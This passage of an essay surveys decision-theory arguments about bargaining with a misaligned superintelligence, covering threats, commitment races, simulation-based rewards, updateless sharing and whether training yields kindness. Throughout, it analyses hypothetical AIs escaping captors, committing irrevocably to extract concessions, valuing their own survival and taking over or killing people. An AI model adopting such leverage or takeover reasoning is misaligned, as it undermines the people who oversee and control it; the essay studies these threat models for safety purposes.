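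Soares has another reason to expect many opportunists. If an AI gave in to anyone too stubborn to be deterred, other agents would gain by making themselves stubborn and hiding the evidence that they had done it on purpose. If the AI can't tell these imitators from people who were stubborn all along, it can discourage them only by refusing both. A superintelligence might be able to tell them apart, but Soares expects it would then use its understanding of humans to defeat the stubborn people in some other way.

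Human captors would have trouble being stubborn. They would have to spend resources punishing the AI even though they knew it had refused and that punishing it would change nothing. Someone who defends the threat because it might work is an opportunist. If the captors can't tell whether the AI gave in, its refusal doesn't affect what they do, so it might as well ignore them.

### Is keeping the AI locked up a threat?

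If LDT agents respond to offers and ignore threats, it matters whether "we will release you if you pay us half" is an offer or a threat. In 1984, Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. When one person says she will do something unless another complies, Parfit calls it a warning if doing it would be worse for the other person but not for her, and a threat if it would be worse for both of them.

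By this test, the same statement can be a warning or a threat, depending on the captors' situation. Suppose the AI offers them 1 percent of the universe, and they say they will keep it locked up unless it offers half. If they could hold it safely and build a good future without it, they might lose nothing by refusing the 1 percent, so their statement would be a warning. If a rival AI were going to kill them next month, they would lose the 1 percent by refusing and the AI would lose everything, so their statement would be a threat. An AI that knew about the rival might then refuse on principle to raise its offer.

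Another commenter on Soares's post remarked that a misaligned AI is in a sense already threatening people, and that "threat" is hard to define. Whether the captors are making a threat depends on what one takes as the normal state of affairs. If the AI would ordinarily be free, its captors are demanding concessions to stop harming it. If it would ordinarily not exist, they are offering it half the universe. LDT by itself doesn't settle which description is right, and an AI could prefer the one that left it with more.

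Parfit also described how a policy of ignoring threats can go wrong. Two people share an island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Later the enslaver forgets about the change and, from habit, threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought the slave was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it, which is close to what MacAskill and Schwarz say about FDT. Whether or not he was right, the policy works only when the other side remembers it and takes it into account.

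### Commitment races

Parfit's islander gained by making his commitment before the bomber had reason to expect it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AIs could end up racing to make such commitments. He is concerned with agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. When two such agents drive toward each other in a game of chicken, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins.

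An agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of her commitment while still undecided, whether or not she committed earlier in time. An agent who thinks longer may discover what others have committed to and adapt to it, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought very much. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo thinks that AIs able to rewrite themselves would have strong incentives to do it early.

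Two agents risk making incompatible commitments before either knows about the other. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lead them into war.

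The two standards can lead to quite different splits. Suppose two AIs must divide a stock of matter, and one can use all of it while the other can use only half. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives two thirds to the first AI and one third to the second, so that each gets two thirds of what it could use. If the first AI sincerely thinks it is owed two thirds and the second has committed to punishing anyone who asks for more than half, they will fight over a sixth of the matter.

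A captive AI could try the same tactic against its captors. It could show them that it was irrevocably committed to keeping 99.99 percent and argue that any other AI they might build would make the same demand. If the captors always adapted to the commitments they found, they would accept 0.01 percent. If they had bound themselves to insist on half, there would be no deal and the AI would stay confined. The commenter who defended small bargains assumed that the captors would not give in to such a demand. The captors could also try to avoid learning about the AI's commitments, much as a driver in a game of chicken could wear a blindfold so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. But they would find it hard to judge whether the AI was trustworthy without learning what it had committed to.

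Yudkowsky thinks that sane agents would not get into these races, because they would not reward the winner. He considers a game in which two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. If she demands $9, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9. In both cases she averages slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by demanding more, however early she committed to it. Under this rule, when the players disagree slightly about what is fair, both sides lose a little on average, but the disagreement doesn't lead to war.

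The rule assumes a view of fairness, and a misaligned AI's view might be very different from its captors'. Suppose the AI thought a billionth of the universe was a fair share for humans, and they demanded half. Following Yudkowsky's rule, it would agree with a probability of about two in a billion. Other participants in the discussion objected that an opponent could also punish people for holding the wrong view of fairness, to pressure them into changing it. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would play in a way that gave nobody a reason to try this.

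Kokotajlo mostly agrees that fully rational agents would cope. He is less confident about the AIs people will actually build, which might adopt cruder ideas early and commit themselves before they know better. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged a basic structural issue that he doesn't know how to resolve. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) explains why intelligence alone may not help. Each side has to choose a strategy while uncertain about the other, and the best strategy given that uncertainty may carry some risk of a fight, even though both can see afterwards that some agreement would have left them better off.

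A more recent attempt to solve the problem shows how hard it is to dismiss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an AI could easily resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into a disaster.

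### Did Yudkowsky once think that humans could cooperate with such an AI?

Soares treats the hope for a friendly bargain as a misunderstanding of LDT. Wei Dai thinks that Yudkowsky may have encouraged it. Around 2009, Dai and Yudkowsky argued about Dai's article "Smart Losers", which described how being known to be smart can hurt a player in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Smart players can tell which rounds nobody else will observe, and they defect in those rounds. Others come to expect this and stop cooperating with them. Yudkowsky told Dai to retract the article. He argued that if less intelligent players can predict that smart players will defect in secret, smart players will see this and cooperate instead.

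In comments on Soares's post some 15 years later, Dai said this view seemed to imply that if alignment proved unsolvable, humans should cooperate by building the AI anyway, and the AI should cooperate by treating them well. Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever said advanced LDT agents would be friendly, as opposed to good at coordinating with each other and not with humans. He said that by "dumb" players he had meant players who couldn't work out which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully, and that he hadn't realised they were talking about humans. Dai replied that his own article mentioned humans in its first paragraph, and that Yudkowsky had applied the argument to Dai's reasoning.

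Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Dai's inference would hold only if humans had made their decision to build the AI conditional on its cooperating, which they currently have no way of doing. He thought this made it misleading to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dai pointed out that players in a prisoner's dilemma normally can't condition on each other's choices, by design. Yudkowsky contributed the idea that they might do so anyway, by simulation or logical inference. Habryka answered that players usually at least know whom they are facing, and conceded that the analogy was reaching its limits.

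The old comments give each of them some support. Yudkowsky told Dai, a human, that Dai was running "a very small and simple computation" when he predicted what smart players would do, and that those players would take it into account. But in the same comment he warned that Dai would suffer if they calculated that his predictions of them were wrong, because his action would then not depend on theirs. So Yudkowsky's early view already included Soares's sensitivity requirement. Dai recalls that Yudkowsky was then too optimistic about people's ability to meet it.

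Habryka guessed that if people could reliably predict whether an AI would reward them for creating it, and could engineer one that they predicted would, Yudkowsky would still expect that AI to be glad to trade. But Habryka thought predicting a future AI that well might be harder than giving it human values.

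## Does the bargain require values the AI would need to hold already?

If Habryka is right that predicting an AI might be harder than giving it human values, people able to bargain with an AI might not need to. Soares makes a broader version of this objection in his 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, saying that such a trade involves solving many standard alignment problems. The objection combines separate claims about where concern for people could come from, how to state the terms, how to check them, and what values the AI must already hold. Some of these claims are much weaker when people ask for little, or when someone other than the AI's captors compensates the AI.

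### Where could concern for people come from?

An agent's decision theory doesn't determine its goals, so switching a paperclip maximiser from CDT to FDT changes only which acts it expects to yield more paperclips. An AI with no concern for people will therefore spare them only if it expects to gain from doing so, which usually requires someone who does care about them to give it something it wants in return.

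The AI's trading partner doesn't have to be human. Soares thinks a paperclip maximiser might scan human brains before destroying them, in case it later meets aliens who would trade paperclips for the scans. Friendly aliens might then give the copied people somewhere to live. But he points out that this wouldn't depend on the AI's decision theory, because the compassion would come from the aliens and a CDT agent could trade the scans just as well.

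Defenders of the hope can accept all this. Matolcsi says that his scheme contains no clever trick, and that people in luckier worlds would simply be giving up resources to save people in unluckier ones. Decision theory matters to such deals because it can let them work when the two sides never meet, or when one side has to do its part first. Some people try to derive concern for others from updatelessness itself, but their argument works only for an AI that treats its own values as a matter of chance.

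### Stating the terms

Anyone who bargains for help has to say what help they want. Soares imagines captors who want only diamonds and offer the AI its freedom if it will turn half the universe into them. When the AI asks what a diamond is, they answer that it is carbon atoms, each bound to four others in a tetrahedral pattern, but this leaves so much open that the AI could satisfy it with something worthless to them. A good future is much harder to describe than a diamond. The captors could ask the AI to make them smarter and consult them later, but then they would have to specify which changes to their minds would preserve their values.

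The captors also need to look inside the AI and confirm that its commitment uses the concept they had in mind. Suppose people trained it on examples they had labelled good or bad. Some labels will be wrong, because some bad things look good. Once the AI is smart enough to review the examples, it can consider whether the labels match what is good or what people would call good. The wrong labels are evidence that they match what people would call good, so a promise to produce "good" things would include things that only look good. The captors could instead ask for whatever they would endorse on reflection, but the AI might have many similar concepts, most of which would lead to bad results.

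Soares thinks that bargaining for good things requires a complete solution to the outer alignment problem, the task of specifying the right goal for an AI. He doesn't consider this impossible, but he guesses that anyone who managed it could, with much more work, build an aligned AI instead of bargaining.

A superintelligence would probably know what its captors meant, but a paperclip maximiser has no reason to act on that knowledge unless its reward depends on doing what they meant. Captors who must decide before they release it can reward only what they can check by then. If they can't tell the right commitment from a worthless one that resembles it, the AI will choose whichever lets it make more paperclips.

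Asking for less matter doesn't remove the problem. Soares imagines an AI that gives humanity a few kilograms of extremely efficient computer to live in. He expects most people would quickly go mad if the computer immediately gave everyone exactly what they wished for.

### Guessing what people would reward

Matolcsi thinks his version avoids the outer alignment problem. In his scheme, the simulators watch what an AI does after it takes over a simulated world and then decide how to reward it, so nobody has to define the good beforehand. The AI has to guess what the simulators will reward, which Matolcsi compares to predicting, during training, which answers people will rate highly. He grants that this guess is harder, because the AI has never interacted with the simulators. But a paperclip maximiser could make it without caring about people or sharing the simulators' values.

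He also makes the guess easier by asking for less than the best possible world. He wants the AI to leave people alive on Earth, prevent other catastrophes with as little interference as possible, and let later generations grow up and continue the human project.

Under his terms, an AI that slightly misjudged what he wanted would also lose only part of its reward. An AI that left people alone would get ten planets, minus a deduction proportional to the number of people it killed while taking over, so it would lose one planet for killing a tenth of humanity. It would still get two planets if it permanently left only some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but ran copies of their minds, provided the copies had similar experiences. It could earn another ten by improving the Earth in ways that he approved of and the inhabitants didn't really object to.

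Soares's point about labels still partly applies here, because an AI that predicts approval has a reason to produce whatever wins approval, including things that only look good. Matolcsi answers that those rewarding the AI would have their own superintelligent AIs to examine the results, so they would be much harder to fool than the people who labelled the training examples. The AI would also have to guess the preferences of strangers. Humans offering rewards might disagree a great deal about how to improve the world, but far more of them would probably agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone.

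"Leave people alone" has unclear cases too. Matolcsi wants the AI to let people live freely for at least a billion years, intervening only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with a new technology. In that time, the AI would have to judge many times whether a technology was that dangerous. But most mistakes would leave people alive, whereas a mistake in defining the good could leave half the universe with nothing of value.

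### If people can check a promise, do they need it?

Soares thinks a bargain is harder to verify than unconditional help. In either case, captors have to check that the AI will do what they really want, that its commitment binds its whole mind, and that no hidden part will later overwrite the commitment. For a bargain, they must also check that the AI will still think the deal is worth keeping long after its release. Soares therefore argues that anyone able to make such a deal with a misaligned AI doesn't need to.

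He is right about checking, but people also need an AI that passes the check. Suppose one in a thousand of the AIs they know how to build would help unconditionally. Even with a perfect test, they would have to build a thousand on average to find one, and the others would be superintelligences that wanted to escape. An offer could give the others a reason to help.

Soares's own alternative addresses this difficulty. The captive paperclip maximiser earns a tiny share by writing a new AI that its captors can verify. Because that share is part of the new AI's design, the captors can check everything before they release anything, and they never have to trust the paperclip maximiser to keep its word. This improves on the original bargain, provided the captors can verify that the new AI will do what humanity wants.

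A narrow promise is easier to verify than good values in one respect, because recognising that the people on Earth are alive and free takes much less philosophy than recognising that distant galaxies contain a good future. Soares similarly concedes that getting an AI to do good is harder than getting it to carry out one limited act that ends the immediate danger from AI.

But narrowing the promise does little to show that the AI will keep it. A hidden part of the AI could overwrite a commitment to leave people alone as easily as a commitment to make the world good, and either commitment has to survive in every successor the AI builds. Matolcsi admits that the AI might find it hard to bind its successors, since it would basically have to solve alignment to do so. He would give the AI as much time as it needed, and he thinks it would be wise for the AI to solve the problem anyway before building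 smarter successors.

So a captor who could verify a promise to leave people alone would have solved a large part of the alignment problem, but she might still not know how to give an AI good values. Soares's comparison remains valid if it is between an AI that leaves people alone because of a deal and one that leaves them alone unconditionally. The second would be easier to verify, and if she could find or build it, she wouldn't need the bargain. That wouldn't mean she could build an AI that would make the universe good.

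The argument doesn't apply when people in another world check the AI's behavior. In Matolcsi's proposal, these people have already solved alignment, but they can't build an aligned AI in a world that a misaligned one has taken over, so they can help the people there only by giving that AI a reason to spare them. They can also watch a simulated AI act before they reward it, whereas people who still control an AI have to predict what it will do once they can no longer stop it.

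### What the AI must already want

An offer gives an AI a reason to act only if the AI wants what is on offer. Soares considers captors who promise to use some of their half of the universe to run many copies of the AI and reward the copies that behave generously, in the hope that the AI will think it is probably one of them. Suppose the rewards come to 1 percent of the universe. A paperclip maximiser gets 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 of the universe if it hands over half and all of it if it hands over nothing, so it hands over nothing. Running more copies doesn't change this, because the maximiser cares about the total number of paperclips, not about what happens to any particular copy.

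The plan looks more promising if the AI cares only about its own sensory observations, since it might then give great weight to the chance that it is a copy. But getting an AI to have that goal is itself an alignment problem. Soares thinks training is more likely to produce an AI that pursues various things that happened to accompany reward.

Matolcsi's proposal has a related problem, because it offers the AI planets outside the world it can see. Suppose the AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it spares the Earth, it gives up one planet in the real case and gains ten in the simulated case. Let *w* be the value it places on a planet outside the world it sees, relative to one inside. On average, sparing the Earth loses it 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and gains it 0.5 × 10*w* = 5*w*, so it spares the Earth if *w* is greater than one tenth. A paperclip maximiser that counts paperclips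 wherever they are has a *w* of 1, but an AI that only wants to transform the world it sees has a *w* of 0 and would not spare the Earth for any number of planets elsewhere.

An AI might also dismiss the idea of simulators it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that such an AI wouldn't manage to take over the world, though he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take such an argument seriously.

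The bargain with captors requires an AI that will keep its side after its release, and training might not produce one. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an acausal decision theory can maximise expected utility, as the theory calculates it, without gaining its followers more resources. Selection therefore needn't favour such agents. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will follow something like CDT. The captors' bargain would then fail, but he thinks such an AI might still respond to rewards from those who actually ran the simulations.

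Some AIs would be much easier to bargain with than a paperclip maximiser because their goals can be fully satisfied. Suppose an AI cares only about its own survival, thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation or the real world, and would survive in the real world whatever it chose. The simulators in Matolcsi's proposal guarantee its survival if it hands power to a new AI that is aligned with humans and will protect its predecessor. If it only spares people, they let it survive with a probability of 50 percent, and if it harms them needlessly, with a probability of at most 25 percent.

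| What the AI does | Its chance of survival |
|---|---|
| **Harms people** | at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% |
| **Spares people** | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% |
| **Hands power to an aligned AI** | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 100% |

This AI could have reason to give up the universe, which a paperclip maximiser would never do for ten planets. Matolcsi is unsure that it would, because the AI might prefer to conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy survive. He doesn't know how to compare the two plans.

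*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies a similar idea to the period when people are still in control. If an AI wants people to reinforce its behaviour, for example, developers could do so fairly easily in a copy that they don't use for critical work, as long as the AI doesn't care which copy they reinforce. But Redwood Research warns that once such AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, there is still a high risk that they will take control. An AI with modest wants may still gain from making sure that nobody can ever stop satisfying those wants.

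The AI must also want something that decent people are willing to provide. Matolcsi thinks that training on human data could give an AI strong preferences about what happens to people or other sentient beings, and that some of those preferences would be unacceptable. If it loved hunting foxes, he would offer it 30 planets instead of ten, on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. He thinks there would be no acceptable compromise with some AIs.

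None of these traits amounts to caring about people, and a paperclip maximiser could have all the traits needed for Matolcsi's smaller request. So it is too strong to say that an AI must share human values before anyone can bargain with it. But nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI has even these traits, so people would be relying partly on luck.

### Might training make an AI kind anyway?

Soares reports that some people who hear his arguments hope instead that training, especially alongside other agents, might make an AI care about what others want. The AI's concern for others would then come from its goals rather than from decision theory. In *Niceness is unnatural*, another post from 2022, Soares describes the evidence for this view before rejecting it. Humans can often detect people who want to make deals but don't really care about their partners, and such people do less well as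 a result. If caring about others is a reliable way to succeed among them, an AI might learn to care too.

Soares replies that an AI could get the benefits of kindness in other ways. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but an AI could win allies by building a record of honesty, making its mind easy to read, or merging with them. Even if it adopted some of its partners' goals, its version of kindness would depend on many details, such as how long its patience lasted and which kinds of cheating it minded. He expects a very different mind to fill in these details in ways that people wouldn't recognise as kind.

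Empathy may depend on a quirk of the human brain. Soares finds it plausible that people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI might represent people quite differently from how it represents itself, and so might never develop empathy.

Soares also worries that an AI would lose its kindness when it thought about its own goals. Suppose training has made it kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to distant people or drop it altogether. It might also work out from game theory how to get the advantages of kindness without being kind. Soares admits that each example is unlikely on its own, but he uses them to show that small differences in how an AI resolves its inner conflicts could greatly change its behavior.

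Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Soares is far too confident that an AI will have no kindness at all. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares claims that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on many causes, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

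Christiano also draws the opposite conclusion from the many accidents that made humans kind. If ten separate factors each made people a little kinder, other minds will probably have some such factors too, and the more factors there are, the less likely humans are to be an extreme case. AIs also learn by imitating people, in an environment where treating people well is rewarded. He takes seriously the counterargument that training could eventually remove an AI's kindness, because developers keep training it as it becomes smarter, whereas evolution shaped humans while they weren't very clever. But he thinks this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

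Soares answers that a slight concern for people could easily take the wrong form. An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful wishers would survive. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares suspects that even humans who met a young alien species would try to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano thinks many more forms of concern would be good enough. He argues that most people would try something else if the creatures they were helping hated the help, and that they could avoid killing those creatures without a theory of what the creatures would want on reflection. The exchange somewhat raised Soares's expectation that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them.

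Christiano's argument seems strong enough that we shouldn't be nearly certain an AI would be wholly indifferent to people. It gives much less reason to think an AI would make a large sacrifice for them, and he doesn't claim that it would. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

### Which requests does the objection defeat?

How much a bargain requires depends on what people ask for and who pays.

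| Request | Defining what people want | Checking | What the AI must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Captors ask for half the universe, used well** | The captors must do it fully before release | Unconditional help would be easier to verify | It pays after it is free |
| **Captors ask it to leave people alone** | A rough definition may do | Unconditional restraint would be easier to verify | It pays after it is free |
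| **Payers in another world ask it to leave people alone** | The AI guesses, and can be somewhat wrong | The payers have already solved alignment | It values things outside the world it sees |
| **Payers in another world ask it to hand power to an aligned AI** | The AI must work out what "aligned" means | The payers have already solved alignment | It also wants something it can have enough of |

Decision theory doesn't make the AI care about people in any of these cases. Unless training has made the AI at least slightly kind, it will grant even the smallest request only if someone gives it something in return. Soares's objection is strongest against captors who ask for half the universe, because they would have to specify a good future and verify that the AI would create it. It is weakest against trading partners in another world who ask the AI only to leave people alone, though the AI must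 still care about what they can give it.

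## Could an updateless AI treat its own values as a matter of chance?

A paperclip maximiser usually has no reason to spare anyone unless it gets something in return, but updatelessness might give it a reason. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent hands over $100 after losing a coin toss because a policy of paying looked best before the toss. The values an AI gets from training are also partly a matter of luck. If an AI followed the policy it would have chosen before it had any particular values, it might use part of the universe to satisfy other values it could have had, including human ones.

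A commenter on Soares's 2022 post suggested that a fully worked-out UDT might tell an agent to go "all the way back" to a point where it didn't know which agent it was. The commenter said that most of whatever hope they had in decision theory came from this possibility, but that they had not thought about it much and it could be crazy.

### Sharing as insurance

Suppose training is equally likely to produce an AI that wants paperclips or an AI that wants what humans want. Whichever AI it produces takes all the reachable resources. Each AI has diminishing returns, so a share *s* (from 0 to 1) of a world's resources spent on what it wants is worth √*s* to it. Each also cares about what happens in the world where the other AI exists.

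If both AIs would keep everything, each expects 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5 before training determines which one wins. If both would hand over half, each gets half whichever one wins, so each expects √0.5, or about 0.71. In general, if the winner hands over a share *x*, each expects 0.5√(1 − *x*) + 0.5√*x*.

| Share the winner hands over | Expected value with square-root utility | Expected value with linear utility |
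|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **1%** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **10%** | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| **50%** | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The promise works like insurance. A homeowner pays premiums because a dollar is worth more to her after a fire than before it. Here, a 1 percent share takes about 0.005 from the winner and gives the loser 0.1, 20 times as much.

A promise to share is worth nothing in advance to an AI with linear utility, such as the standard paperclip maximiser, because the winner loses exactly as much as the loser gains. An AI with diminishing returns could gain, but only if the returns diminish separately in each possible world. If it instead thought that both worlds were real and cared about the square root of their combined paperclips, it would be indifferent between one full world and two half-full ones.

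An AI has less reason to share if training was more likely to produce it. Suppose training had a 90 percent chance of producing the paperclip AI, and each possible AI would hand over the same share. Judged before training, the paperclip AI's expected value is 0.9 if nothing is shared, and sharing raises it only if the share is below about 5 percent. A share of 1 percent raises it to about 0.905 and raises the other AI's expected value from 0.1 to about 0.19.

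Once training is over, the AI knows that it won. Handing over half would lower its utility from 1 to 0.71 and bring it nothing in its own world, so only an updateless AI would do it. It would also need a reason to think that the other AI would have done the same. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that an agent can safely use UDT on her own initiative when all the players have the same utility function. A paperclip maximiser and an AI with human values have different utility functions, unless they count as a single agent that hasn't yet learned its values.

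### Ignorance of one's values doesn't always lead to sharing

An agent that didn't know its values might devote all its resources to whichever values were easiest to satisfy. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI can find out which one humans value within three seconds of being switched on.

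If each set of values concerns only the world in which humans hold it, the best policy is to find out whether humans love rainbows or puppies and make whichever they love. This policy is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But the values might also count what happens in the other possible world, which Demski calls being a "nosy neighbor". Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while finding out is still worth 95, so a UDT agent would fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies.

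The insurance argument requires nosy values, because otherwise neither AI benefits from what the other hands over. So if good lives are harder to make than paperclips, an AI that reasoned this way with linear utility might make only paperclips, even if training had given it human values. The result also depends on how one compares the two utility scales. For example, the same AI would make only puppies if someone doubled all the scores for puppies.

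Demski's remedy is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the possible values. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from an AI that updated on the evidence, and the updateless AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains above that level. Changing the units in which one side's utility is measured doesn't change which policy is chosen. In the square-root example, the product is largest when each side gets half of each world. With linear utility, there are no gains to divide, so the AI makes puppies if humans value puppies and rainbows if they value rainbows.

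One reader objected that if the values are nosy, the AI should make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if humans turned out to love puppies. His answer makes sense for an AI that is trying to learn what humans value, because it could get those values wrong. A paperclip maximiser isn't trying to learn anyone else's values, so it has no similar reason to protect values it doesn't have.

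Bargaining also fails if the possible values include exact opposites, because any policy that helps one side hurts the other. Demski suggests that the AI might have to consider only a coalition of values, chosen so that it very probably includes human ones. People designing an AI could choose such a coalition, but a misaligned AI would choose for itself and might leave human values out.

### How far back should an agent go?

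Christiano thinks people who can commit to something like UDT from now on should obviously do so. He had no doubts about judging his decisions from roughly what he knew in 2012. He was unsure whether to go back to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, or to an idealised version of his first coherent beliefs. He also asked whether to go back to a state in which he was mostly ignorant of his own values, or even of basic arithmetic.

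What humans would get depends on the point from which the AI judges its choices. At the end of training, a paperclip maximiser already knows what it wants and has nothing to insure against. Before training, it could have ended up with any of the goals that its developers' methods might produce. Earlier still, it might have been almost any agent. Suppose it could have been any of a million equally likely agents, all with square-root utility. Compared with one agent taking everything, sharing equally would raise each agent's expected utility from a millionth to a thousandth of the utility of having everything, but each would get only a millionth of the resources. Judging from an earlier point can therefore strengthen the case for sharing while shrinking the humans' share.

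Any particular stopping point is hard to defend. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes someone who resolves to judge all his future choices by his current beliefs. When he later faces a choice, he could reason that if he had known about updatelessness at 15, he would have made the same resolution with the beliefs he had then. He could decide that only a historical accident had kept him from making it, and act on those earlier beliefs instead.

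An agent can't avoid choosing a starting point by beginning in complete ignorance. Another commenter on updatelessness notes that an agent who knows too little can't work out which policy is best. She therefore has to decide how much of her knowledge to forget, and what she forgets determines what kind of agent she becomes.

She also can't settle the matter by asking which agents win, because agents that share can do better on average across all the agents the AI might have been, but they end up with fewer paperclips in the world that exists. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that without further assumptions, "winning" offers very little guidance about which beliefs and decisions are rational.

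### Which agent might it have been?

There may be no fact about who the AI was before it had its values. Wei Dai's work on UDT assumed that an agent should think of itself as a program. An AI that knows its own source code can then define an action's consequences as whatever would follow logically if that code produced the action. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points out that the code in Dai's original theory includes the agent's utility function. On this view, an agent with different values is a different agent, so a paperclip maximiser couldn't have had other values.

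In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares says that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only that the players share a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Two AIs with different goals could share one. This would let their choices be linked, but it wouldn't give either a reason to weigh the other's goals equally with its own. Another commenter on Soares's 2022 post similarly said that FDT stops treating the agent as special in terms of where a decision is made, but still treats her as special in terms of whose utility counts. The commenter felt that a complete theory might remove both kinds of privilege, but thought this could also be crazy.

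Dai has become less confident in treating agents as programs. He doesn't know how to apply logical decision theory to humans, who don't know their own source code. This makes him somewhat suspicious of the whole approach, though he doesn't think the alternative helps. He mostly stopped working on decision theory with this problem and the problem of logical counterfactuals unsolved. Both problems matter here because an AI that wondered whether it might have been human would need to know what it and a human had in common as decision-makers.

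### What a self-modifying CDT agent becomes

An AI that starts with CDT and can rewrite itself has reason to change only how it handles dilemmas that haven't yet begun. People call the result "son-of-CDT". If the AI rewrites itself on Tuesday, its successor takes one box if Newcomb's predictor examines it on Wednesday, but takes both if the predictor examined the AI on Monday.

Training settled the AI's values before it could rewrite anything, so they were already fixed by Tuesday, as Monday's prediction was. Training might instead have produced an AI with human values, but nothing the actual AI does on Tuesday can cause that other AI to have been more generous. The actual AI therefore has no reason to make its successor honour a deal with the other one. It could make the successor updateless, but the successor would still take into account what the AI knew on Tuesday, including that it wanted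 paperclips.

An AI would have a reason to share if it were still undecided which AI would take over. Suppose two AIs with diminishing returns to resources both exist, and each is equally likely to take over. Both would gain from a binding agreement that the winner will share with the loser, and even CDT agents could make this deal. But human values would benefit only if one of the AIs held them or if people could take part in the deal.

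An AI that already followed UDT wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would still need a reason to use a prior from before it had goals. Its present goals don't give it one, because using that prior would mean giving up paperclips in the only world it can observe.

### Does the other world count?

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that once an agent knows how a coin landed, she should stop choosing as if she didn't, because the world in which it landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". DiGiovanni thinks an agent who can commit before a counterfactual mugging should commit to paying, but one who is "born into" the problem after the toss shouldn't pay. An AI is likewise born into its values, with no chance to commit before they were determined.

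His view can lead to a guaranteed loss, which he illustrates with bets. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on heads and loses slightly less than $15 on tails. They then put her to sleep. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she remembers no earlier waking. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet that loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. She thinks tails is more likely when she wakes, because tails leads to more wakings. If she follows EDT, she accepts every bet and loses about $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

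DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would commit to taking only the first bet. If she couldn't, he sees no reason for her to refuse a bet that looks good when she wakes. He admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that choices should be best from the earlier point of view. But a newly trained AI, unlike Beauty on Sunday, never had a chance to commit itself before learning anything, so it would share only if it accepted that principle anyway.

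*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* discusses an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it is created, before it can commit to anything. The essay argues that refusing to pay makes sense in that case only given some claim about reality, such as that other possible worlds exist. Its author finds such claims plausible but thinks defenders of FDT should state them openly. In the comments, one reader compares the case to poker, where the best strategy sometimes requires a player to fold after a roll of the dice, even though raising would win more on average in that hand. The reader says nobody thinks this requires metaphysics. The author replies that people usually play poker repeatedly, so their intuitions about it may not carry over to a single game.

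An agent could also care about worlds that don't exist. The essay's author doubts that anyone would care about something they didn't feel was in some way real. Even if an AI could do so, the goals a paperclip maximiser got from training, not its decision theory, would determine whether it cared about paperclips in a world that never happened.

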